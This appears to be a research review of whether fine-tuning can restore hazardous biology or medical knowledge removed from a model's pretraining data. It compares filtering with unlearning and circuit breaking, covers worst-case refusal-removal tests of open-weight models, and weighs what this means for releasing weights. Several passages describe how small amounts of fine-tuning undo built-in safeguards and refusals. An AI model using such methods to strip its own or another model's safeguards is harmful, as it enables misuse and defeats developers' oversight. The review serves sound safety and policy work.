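When a model can't answer new questions about a text it has trained on, the cause is mostly that the training data was small and repetitive. In the Active Reading experiment, changing how the generated text was written raised accuracy on the Wikipedia questions from 26% with paraphrases to 66%, with the same model, source documents and amount of text. Small, repetitive data also explains the large gap between fine-tuning and retrieval in the 2023 comparisons, at least for collections of a few hundred documents. Training for more epochs on the original sentences would not have closed that gap.

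Continued pretraining still requires a lot of training per fact. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the EntiGraph work, describes learning from small specialised collections as highly data-inefficient. Expanding the documents into synthetic text compensates for this, but the computation required grows with the number of documents. WikiExpert was trained for four passes over more than 150,000 synthetic tokens per article, and it still answered three quarters of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly.

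Questions that require reasoning about the documents also remain harder after training. On the full FinanceBench set, Llama scored 27% after Active Reading, compared with 44% when it had the right document in the prompt. Han and colleagues got much better results on the same test, but they used an instruction-tuned model and practice questions with explained answers, so training in how to use the facts probably explains some of the difference.

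Expansion also teaches only what the source contains or implies, plus anything the writing model adds from its own memory. *It's All Training* tests this on a larger model trained entirely on synthetic text. When asked about subjects from its source articles, the model declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of its checkable claims were correct. For other subjects, it declined 67% of the time, and 62% of its checkable claims were correct.

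The writing model may add false statements to the text it generates. *It's All Training* criticises EntiGraph and Active Reading for not checking this text against the source, so the trained model can learn those statements as fact. A retrieval system can also make mistakes, but its user can check the retrieved passage.

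## If hazardous knowledge is left out of pretraining, can fine-tuning put it back?

Fine-tuning can restore some of the missing knowledge, but published results seem to differ on how quickly. In one experiment, models with 6.9 billion parameters still scored below a model trained on unfiltered data on biology questions after about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing subject. In another, a smaller model needed only 100,000 tokens to predict medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Much of the difference probably comes from what was measured, because a model can get better at predicting text on a subject before it learns many facts about it.

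### Why a filtered model is a direct test

A developer who wants to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model can train it normally and then suppress the knowledge, either with refusal training or with unlearning methods, which disrupt the model's internal processing of the subject. Alternatively, the developer can use pretraining data filtering, which removes text on the subject before pretraining so that the model never learns it.

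Adversarial fine-tuning is meant to give a released model a capability that its developer tried to keep out. If the developer suppressed the knowledge, the facts may still be in the weights, and fine-tuning may only have to make them retrievable again, whereas if the developer filtered the facts out of the pretraining data, fine-tuning has to teach them. Researchers can estimate how much a filtered model would otherwise have known by training a model of the same size in the same way on unfiltered data.

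Filters always miss some documents, and models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short phrases quoted in English documents.

The language-model experiments also use proxy knowledge, which is harmless but correlates with hazardous knowledge or stands in for it. They measure how hard it is to restore missing knowledge of a subject, not how much a model with that knowledge restored would help someone who wanted to cause harm.

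### Measuring biology knowledge without rewarding guesses

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model saw unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents related to dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. In the main stage of pretraining, a keyword filter removed about 8% of documents. In the final stage, "strong" filtering used the same keyword filter and removed about 9%, while "weak" filtering had a small classifier review the documents flagged by the keyword filter and removed about 5%.

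Filtering did little harm to general ability. Across four general tests, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1%, the strongly filtered one 55.5% and the weakly filtered one 57.9%.

O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of the omitted subject with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless proxy for hazardous biology. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three large models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. The team therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way, leaving 868.

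They also tested the models without showing them the answer options. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that make sense only when the options are visible.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
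| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 guessable ones | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

On the full set, the filtered models seem to know a fair amount about the subject, but they do about as well as chance when they cannot compare the answer options. Even the 868 remaining questions contain some clues to the answers. The published scores imply that the three large models answered 27 to 34% of these questions correctly without seeing the question, so the filtered models' scores of 34 to 35% may reflect very little knowledge.

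Filtering might also have given the model less practice at answering multiple-choice questions. To check, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 such questions, after removing any that the keyword filter flagged. Both models gained about two points on the 868 questions, so lack of practice does not explain the gap between them.

### Fine-tuning on the missing subject

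O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the proxy subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. EleutherAI reports in its summary of the work, *Deep Ignorance*, that every model improved but the filtered models remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered baseline.

Suppression added after training failed much sooner than filtering. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations when it processes text on the unwanted subject. Before any fine-tuning, this worked about as well as filtering, but a small amount of fine-tuning returned the model's scores to the unfiltered level. They estimate that filtering withstands more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the suppression methods.

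Fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores. That text cannot have taught the models biology, so the knowledge the circuit-broken models regained must already have been in their weights.

EleutherAI describes the filtered models as tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust, because it does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of what the models saw in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to fine-tune for a hundred steps could easily continue for thousands more. They think good data may be harder to obtain than compute, and note that the WMDP questions and texts, which also cover other subjects, cost over $200,000 to make. They also accept that attacks they did not try might recover more.

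Two of their other experiments show that a higher score does not necessarily mean the model has learned more facts. In one, they altered the models' internal activations directly. This raised the filtered models' scores when the answer options were visible but not when they were hidden, and the team suspects that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

In the other, they used a language model to fill biology documents with errors, then trained filtered models on the documents, hoping to make the subject harder to learn later. Scores on the proxy questions often went up instead. The team suggests that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them choose plausible answers. Some of the improvement after fine-tuning on accurate text could have the same cause.

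### When the text is in the prompt

Filtering does not prevent a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from biology abstracts. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract, as a retrieval system might supply it.

This is consistent with the filter removing specialised facts but not the ability to read scientific prose. EleutherAI suggests the small remaining gap may exist because background knowledge helps a model use what it reads.

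Circuit breaking did stop models from answering these open-book questions, where the prompt contains the answer, so it complements filtering as long as nobody modifies the weights. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or in combination, withstood fine-tuning and text in the prompt together. However, they point out that a person who can find the right text can also read it without the model, so the model may add little in such cases.

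### Medicine as a substitute subject

Small models learn so little about specialised subjects that removing one from the pretraining data makes no measurable difference. Rathi and Radford, who trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, therefore chose to remove medicine and keep biology, a neighbouring subject.

The main method filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an article about farming can lose a clause about food poisoning and keep the rest. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. In a stricter version, called token removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token.

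Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

Here C_filtered is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is the smaller amount an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical articles. For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

The models' training text grows in proportion to their size, so compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 means that the 1.8-billion-parameter filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to about 22 million parameters, which is below the smallest size in the series, so the exact slowdown seems to depend on extrapolation. It is clearer that filtering became more effective as models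 grew, because the filtered models' loss on medical text improved more slowly with compute.

The filtered models also scored about as well as chance on two medical exams. When they answered common health questions in their own words, the token-filtered models were right between a tenth and a twentieth as often as the unfiltered one. When asked how to distinguish a cold from Covid, one wrote a fluent answer in the right format but confused the illness with low temperature, saying that a cold is characterised by "a lack of heat", usually below 10°C.

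Rathi and Radford tested separately how much fine-tuning it takes to reverse the filter, which the 7,000-fold slowdown does not measure. They fine-tuned models on medical articles until their loss matched that of the unfiltered model. For comparison, they applied an unlearning method called RMU, which pushes the model's representations of a subject towards a random vector. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal required 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as RMU, and document filtering only 1.5 times as many. The RMU model began with a loss about three times as high as the token-removal model's, but most of that difference disappeared within a few steps.

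By this measure, document filtering is only slightly better than unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents, but found an advantage of more than tenfold over suppression. They used a different suppression method and also measured answers to questions, while Rathi and Radford measured only loss on text after fine-tuning.

### Recovering the loss with a single book's worth of text

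In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated this kind of test with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. Their filter removed the documents that a classifier rated most medical, up to 20% of all tokens. Their own method, DETER, adds a training step at regular intervals during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles each model needed before its loss on other medical articles matched that of the unfiltered model.

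| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Nothing in the experiment prevented the loss from recovering. With document filtering alone, the largest model's loss recovered after fine-tuning on 0.10 million tokens, or about 75,000 words, the length of a book. DETER raised the requirement about 20-fold, to 2.09 million tokens, but that is still only 0.01% of the text used in pretraining.

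Suppression worked much better during pretraining than afterwards. At 521 million parameters, restoring the knowledge took 13.5 times as much fine-tuning with DETER as with filtering alone. When Glarou and Jaggi applied the same kind of suppression to the finished filtered model, using the same documents, it took only 1.06 times as much. A drawback of suppression during pretraining was a higher loss on correct answers to biology questions. At the largest size, this loss exceeded the unfiltered model's by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

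### Recovered loss and recovered facts

A model is unlikely to regain a whole subject from one book. An unfiltered model with 1.03 billion parameters is trained on about 4 billion tokens from the documents that the filter would remove. Many of those documents are not about medicine, but they contain far more medical text than the 100,000 tokens that restored the loss.

Glarou and Jaggi checked what had recovered by measuring each model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions when its loss on articles first matched the unfiltered model's. The table gives the results for the models with 521 million parameters. Each figure is the model's average loss per answer token minus the unfiltered model's, so zero would mean full recovery.

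| Method | Before fine-tuning | When loss on articles has recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Document filtering with DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 |

With document filtering, the model had caught up on medical articles but was no better at medical questions than before. A gap of 1.54 means it typically gave each token of a correct answer about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model did (e^−1.54 ≈ 0.21). The two smaller models showed the same pattern, with gaps going from 1.36 to 1.39 and from 1.26 to 1.32.

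Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the gap that RMU had added by suppressing knowledge, but left the gap that came from filtering, which had kept the knowledge out of pretraining.

Fine-tuning on articles could have made the models worse at answering questions in general, which would hide some of what they learned about medicine. With document filtering, the loss did rise by 0.09 on general questions and 0.24 on biology. Those increases are small compared with the remaining medical gap of 1.54, so this effect probably hides little of what the models learned about medicine.

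A likely explanation is that the models learned the vocabulary and style of medical articles before they learned the facts. Articles repeat the same section headings, units and phrases such as "patients were randomly assigned", and a model can learn these from a few examples. A specific finding about a drug may appear only once. Similarly, the models that Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned on short questions learned the format in the first epoch or two and most of the new facts later.

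Document filtering also raised the 1.03-billion-parameter model's average loss on medical articles by only 0.21 per token, so fine-tuning did not have to lower the loss much to match the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages and was not fine-tuned on medical articles. A filtered model can therefore match the unfiltered model's loss by getting better at predicting the style of the articles, even if it still predicts their facts less well.

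Suppose that 10 of every 100 tokens depend on medical facts, and that the filtered model's loss is 1.5 higher than the unfiltered model's on each of those tokens and about 0.07 higher on each of the other 90. The average gap is then 0.21. If fine-tuning teaches the filtered model no facts but lowers its loss on each of the 90 tokens by 0.23, its loss on those tokens is about 0.16 lower than the unfiltered model's. Its loss on the 10 medical tokens is still 1.5 higher, but the average gap is close to zero.

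This explanation would reconcile the main results, but it is an inference, because none of these studies measures the loss on facts separately from the loss on style. The split between 10 and 90 tokens is invented. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as much fine-tuning text as Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model needed, but their filtered models still had not caught up on factual questions.

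Loss on text probably overstates how many facts fine-tuning has restored, while question scores may understate the number because they can miss facts that a model has stored but cannot yet produce in its answers.

### Other differences between the experiments

The models also differ in size and training. O'Brien and colleagues used about 80 pretraining tokens per parameter and Glarou and Jaggi about 20, so fine-tuning probably had to reach a higher level of performance to match O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. Size alone does not obviously explain the slower recovery. In the OLMo pretraining experiments, the larger model gained more from each exposure to a new fact, which would suggest that larger models recover faster.

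The filters and subjects also differ. Medicine is broad, and some of its vocabulary appears in biology and everyday writing, so models that never trained on medical documents may already know many of the words they need. The dual-use biology questions cover a narrower, more specialised area, where general knowledge may help less. No published comparison uses the same models and measures for both subjects, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

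Filtering also seems to work better against knowledge than against behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with 1.7 billion parameters that another team had trained with and without toxic and harmful text. The filtered models were only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs precise facts, found in a small share of documents, to answer a specialised scientific question, but not to be abusive or compliant.

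In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning quickly restored some excluded capability in models of biological sequences pretrained on filtered data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* also reports partial recovery. However, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe the predictive ability as modest and unreliable in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. Related sequences share patterns, so a model can generalise from some to others, but learning one isolated fact usually doesn't help it infer another.

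## What do these results imply for the release of open-weight models?

The evidence that fine-tuning adds facts slowly only partly supports the argument that a model's weights are safe to publish once the model has passed a test for dangerous capabilities. It supports the argument for small training runs on a few repetitive examples. If such training adds little knowledge, the modified model can't know much more than the original, so the original's test result roughly limits what the modified model can do. The evidence doesn't extend to larger and more varied training, models that can search for text, or practical skills.

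### Four assumptions

Suppose a developer treats a score of 70 on some test of expert biology as dangerous, and the model it wants to release scores 50. The argument for release is that no modification will add 20 points. This follows only if the score of 50 reflects everything the model can already do, any fine-tuning an adversary can afford adds fewer than 20 points, and text in the prompt can't make up the difference. Performance must also depend mainly on factual knowledge, because the evidence of slow learning concerns facts and may not apply to skills such as working out why an experiment failed.

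### Knowledge that a test can miss

A model may score badly only because it refuses to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of gpt-oss from before OpenAI published its weights in August 2025. The model scored 0 on a set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them. After further training, which among other things removed the refusals, it scored above 20%, OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts.

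Government evaluators have the same difficulty. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai and left its built-in refusals active. CAISI therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Its biology test recorded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so it can't measure the model's knowledge of biology.

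Even with refusals removed, the model stores facts that it can't easily recall. Fine-tuning on other facts can make some of these easier to recall, so a derivative could gain some of the 20 points without learning anything new. A test that removes refusals, lets the model reason and samples many answers would miss fewer of the stored facts.

### What fine-tuning can add

With enough repetition and varied text, a model can learn new facts well enough to answer new questions about them, so slow learning is a limit only when the training budget is fixed.

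The cost of computing time is a weak barrier to restoring filtered knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one fine-tuning run in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments, on models with 6.9 billion parameters, cost about $50. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues describe this as enough to reverse the filter, but the filtered models still lagged after the longest runs, so a $50 run restored only part of the missing knowledge. The estimate also assumes that the adversary has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model.

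Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments used protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of pretraining and then measured the cost of restoring the lost performance by fine-tuning. It was at most about $80, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. Performance on a practical prediction task recovered with less computation than the loss on the sequences did, whereas in the medical text experiments the loss on articles recovered first.

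The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the protein study, concludes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that filtering is effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". It adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. The protein results weaken that justification for specialised biological models. For language models, the evidence is mixed and comes from models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

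### Retrieved text and practical skill

Retrieval adds facts without training, and text in the prompt also helped O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. A model adds little by repeating a passage its user has already found, but more if it can search for the text itself, compare several sources and explain them. Wallace and colleagues report that web browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk in OpenAI's earlier work.

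Practical skill also requires more than facts. After extra training, gpt-oss did well on written biology questions but fell far short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. A modified version of an open-weight model that has learned more facts may still be of limited help to a novice in a laboratory.

But training can improve skills without adding facts, sometimes quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after it released GLM-5.2. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, both versions use the same base model, and every improvement came from post-training, the training stages after pretraining. The table shows Z.ai's results on three computer security tests.

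| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench: developing working exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, two-hour limit | 29 | 105 |

A test of GLM-5.2 in June would have badly underestimated what the same base model could do by August. Z.ai has the staff and computing power of a leading developer, so this doesn't show that an ordinary user could have made the same gains. Computer security is also unusually easy to train models for, because software can check at once whether an exploit works, whereas laboratory work gives slower and more expensive feedback. Still, the example contradicts the general claim that testing one version shows the limit of what later versions can do.

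### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested gpt-oss both as released and after further fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that an adversary could do with it. They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

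They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The adapted model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was openly available, and this conclusion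 contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. They had not given the other open-weight models the same extra training, so the true increase was probably smaller than the difference in scores.

The study doesn't show how much knowledge fine-tuning added to the weights. The adapted model could browse the web during the biology tests, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of its improvement to browsing and the removal of refusals. They also trained it mainly through reinforcement learning, which stored none of the planted secrets in Tan and colleagues' experiments. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more pretraining, including on documents that OpenAI's filter had removed, might have raised the scores further.

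One comparison in the study suggests that such pretraining might not have helped much. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when pretraining gpt-oss, but not when pretraining o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. The two models did about equally well on biology once OpenAI removed their refusals. Halving some datasets is a much weaker intervention than removing a subject, though, so the comparison doesn't show what an adversary could restore after stricter filtering.

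In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The adapted model's improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. Wallace and colleagues trained it on only 264 challenges and attribute most of its failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools. The gains in GLM-5.3 a year later show that a small effect from one training run is poor evidence that more post-training would also do little.

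The comparison with o3 is also out of date. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that they exceeded every human expert score on its question-and-answer tests. Their results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. A model released now may well exceed o3 before anyone modifies it.

### How developers and evaluators tested models in 2026

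Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of testing before the release: internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study of the model's worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether features such as image input or easy customisation might make harmful capabilities easier to use, even if those capabilities were not new.

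Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes the modified versions as "refusal-suppressed variants" for estimating latent capability. Testing such versions shows what the model will do once it stops refusing, so it addresses the first assumption better than testing the released model does. It doesn't show how much more an adversary could teach the model.

Government testing has concentrated on cybersecurity. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by the British and American institutes of a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on July 16, with its weights due by July 27. If evaluators have only days between a model's launch and the release of its weights, they have little time for long fine-tuning experiments.

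Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of the safety organisation Concordia AI says this is the first time that he knows of that a Chinese lab has publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights. A delay gives defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities, but it doesn't limit what people can later do with the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over that.

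### Money, data and expertise

Most people who download a large open-weight model can't do much to change it. Inkling needs 16 Nvidia H200 chips, or eight newer B300s, to run at full precision, and fine-tuning all its weights would take more. Renting 16 H200s costs about $80 an hour at the price Maiwald and colleagues assume, so for an organised group the hardware is more a technical obstacle than a financial one.

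Good data may be harder to get than computing power. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train. The database of known structures used to train it cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. They think scarce data may strongly limit harmful biological models too, but they are uncertain, partly because researchers keep publishing new data and AI agents may help collect what is already public.

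Unreliable recall is another reason for reassurance. Even with reasoning, a fine-tuned model may fail to use what it has learned, or guess instead. Novices would benefit most from the model's help, but they usually can't spot the errors that an expert might notice.

Larger models may also need less training text to learn the same material, as Han and colleagues projected. Maiwald and colleagues found the reverse in protein models, where larger models needed more fine-tuning to recover what the filter had removed. Neither study included a model close to the size of Inkling, so it isn't clear which trend applies to models that large.

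Coding agents, language models that write and run software with little supervision, reduce the expertise needed to fine-tune open-weight models. Righetti and colleagues describe how Lukosiute, who had no background in biology, used one to repeat an earlier experiment on Evo 2, an open-weight genome model whose developers had filtered its training data for safety. The work took one weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused. The modified model got better at predicting sequences it had trained on, but its improvement on new ones was not statistically significant. Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer, and the agent could use published code that the earlier team lacked. The case shows that this kind of work no longer requires training in biology, but it doesn't show that someone with no technical background could do it. Righetti and colleagues consider the modified model low-risk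 because better ones are already public.

An adversary also doesn't need to modify a model personally. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like those of an AI developer. They point out that one capable team can modify a model and publish the result for ordinary users to run. High costs and scarce expertise therefore limit how many people can make a dangerous derivative, but do much less to limit how many can use one.

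*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes open-weight releases as irreversible because users can copy, modify and redistribute the weights without the developer seeing it. Hugging Face, the site that hosts GLM-5.3, counted about 410,000 downloads of it in one month and listed 40 modified versions, nearly all of them compressed copies that are easier to run.

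### Rules on modified models

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has legal duties, such as documenting how the model was made. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, they have to document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines behind this rule are not legally binding, but the Commission uses them when it enforces the Act. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

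This threshold is high for fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the one-third threshold is about 5 trillion. Han and colleagues used 700 million tokens, about one seven-thousandth of that, to teach it the contents of 265 documents well enough to beat retrieval. WikiExpert, which trained on 8 trillion tokens to learn from all of Wikipedia, would exceed the threshold. The rule therefore covers attempts to add knowledge on the scale of an encyclopaedia, but not most attempts to add a specialised subject.

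The same is true of the largest models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A third of that, 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would cost about $11 million at the prices and chip efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume. The adversary in OpenAI's study, with a budget below $10 million, could spend all of it without becoming a provider.

A different rule covers AI systems, the finished products built on models. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), anyone who changes a system in a way that makes it high-risk may become its new provider, even if someone else built the original.

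An adversary would ignore these duties, so the main safeguard is what the original developer must do before release. Developers of open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt from the Act's safety requirements. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't comply. But the FAQ doesn't specify how much fine-tuning the tests should include.

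Tse and colleagues address modification more directly in a voluntary framework written jointly by Concordia AI and Z.ai. They recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves on release. They consider such worst-case tests necessary before publishing weights, and they would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one. They also recommend testing again after any material change to the training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release. By that standard, results for GLM-5.2 could not have justified the release of GLM-5.3. The framework doesn't specify how much compute or data a worst-case test should use, so two developers could follow it and reach very different estimates.

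### What a pre-release claim should state

The claim that fine-tuning can't make a model dangerous is too vague to check. For the invented model that scored 50, the developer could more usefully report that no version scored above 60 after up to $2 million of further training with web search allowed, and say that it will repeat the test in six months.

The training budget should cover data and expert labour as well as computing time, and the claim should describe the kind of training in general terms. Reinforcement learning, short fine-tuning runs and continued pretraining differ so much in how many facts they add that a result for one may not apply to another. The developer should also report scores at several points during training. If scores were still rising when the budget ran out, the final score may understate what the model could learn with more training.

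The claim should include scores from tests with and without tools, because they measure different things. Scores without tools show how much knowledge is in the weights, which a developer needs to know to judge whether filtering has worked. Scores with web search are closer to what a real user could achieve. OpenAI's study gives good evidence about what a user could achieve with search, but little about how much knowledge is in the weights.

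The claim also needs a review date, because models and methods keep improving. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's finding that the best open-weight models were four to five months behind closed ones on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. As stronger open-weight models appear, a claim that a model adds little to what is already public becomes more likely to hold. But cheaper training and better coding agents weaken any claim that no one can make the model dangerous.

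Developers need both kinds of claim. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if none is a large step. If each new model scores 4 points above the best existing one, five releases raise the best score from 50 to 70, though each developer can truthfully say its model added little.
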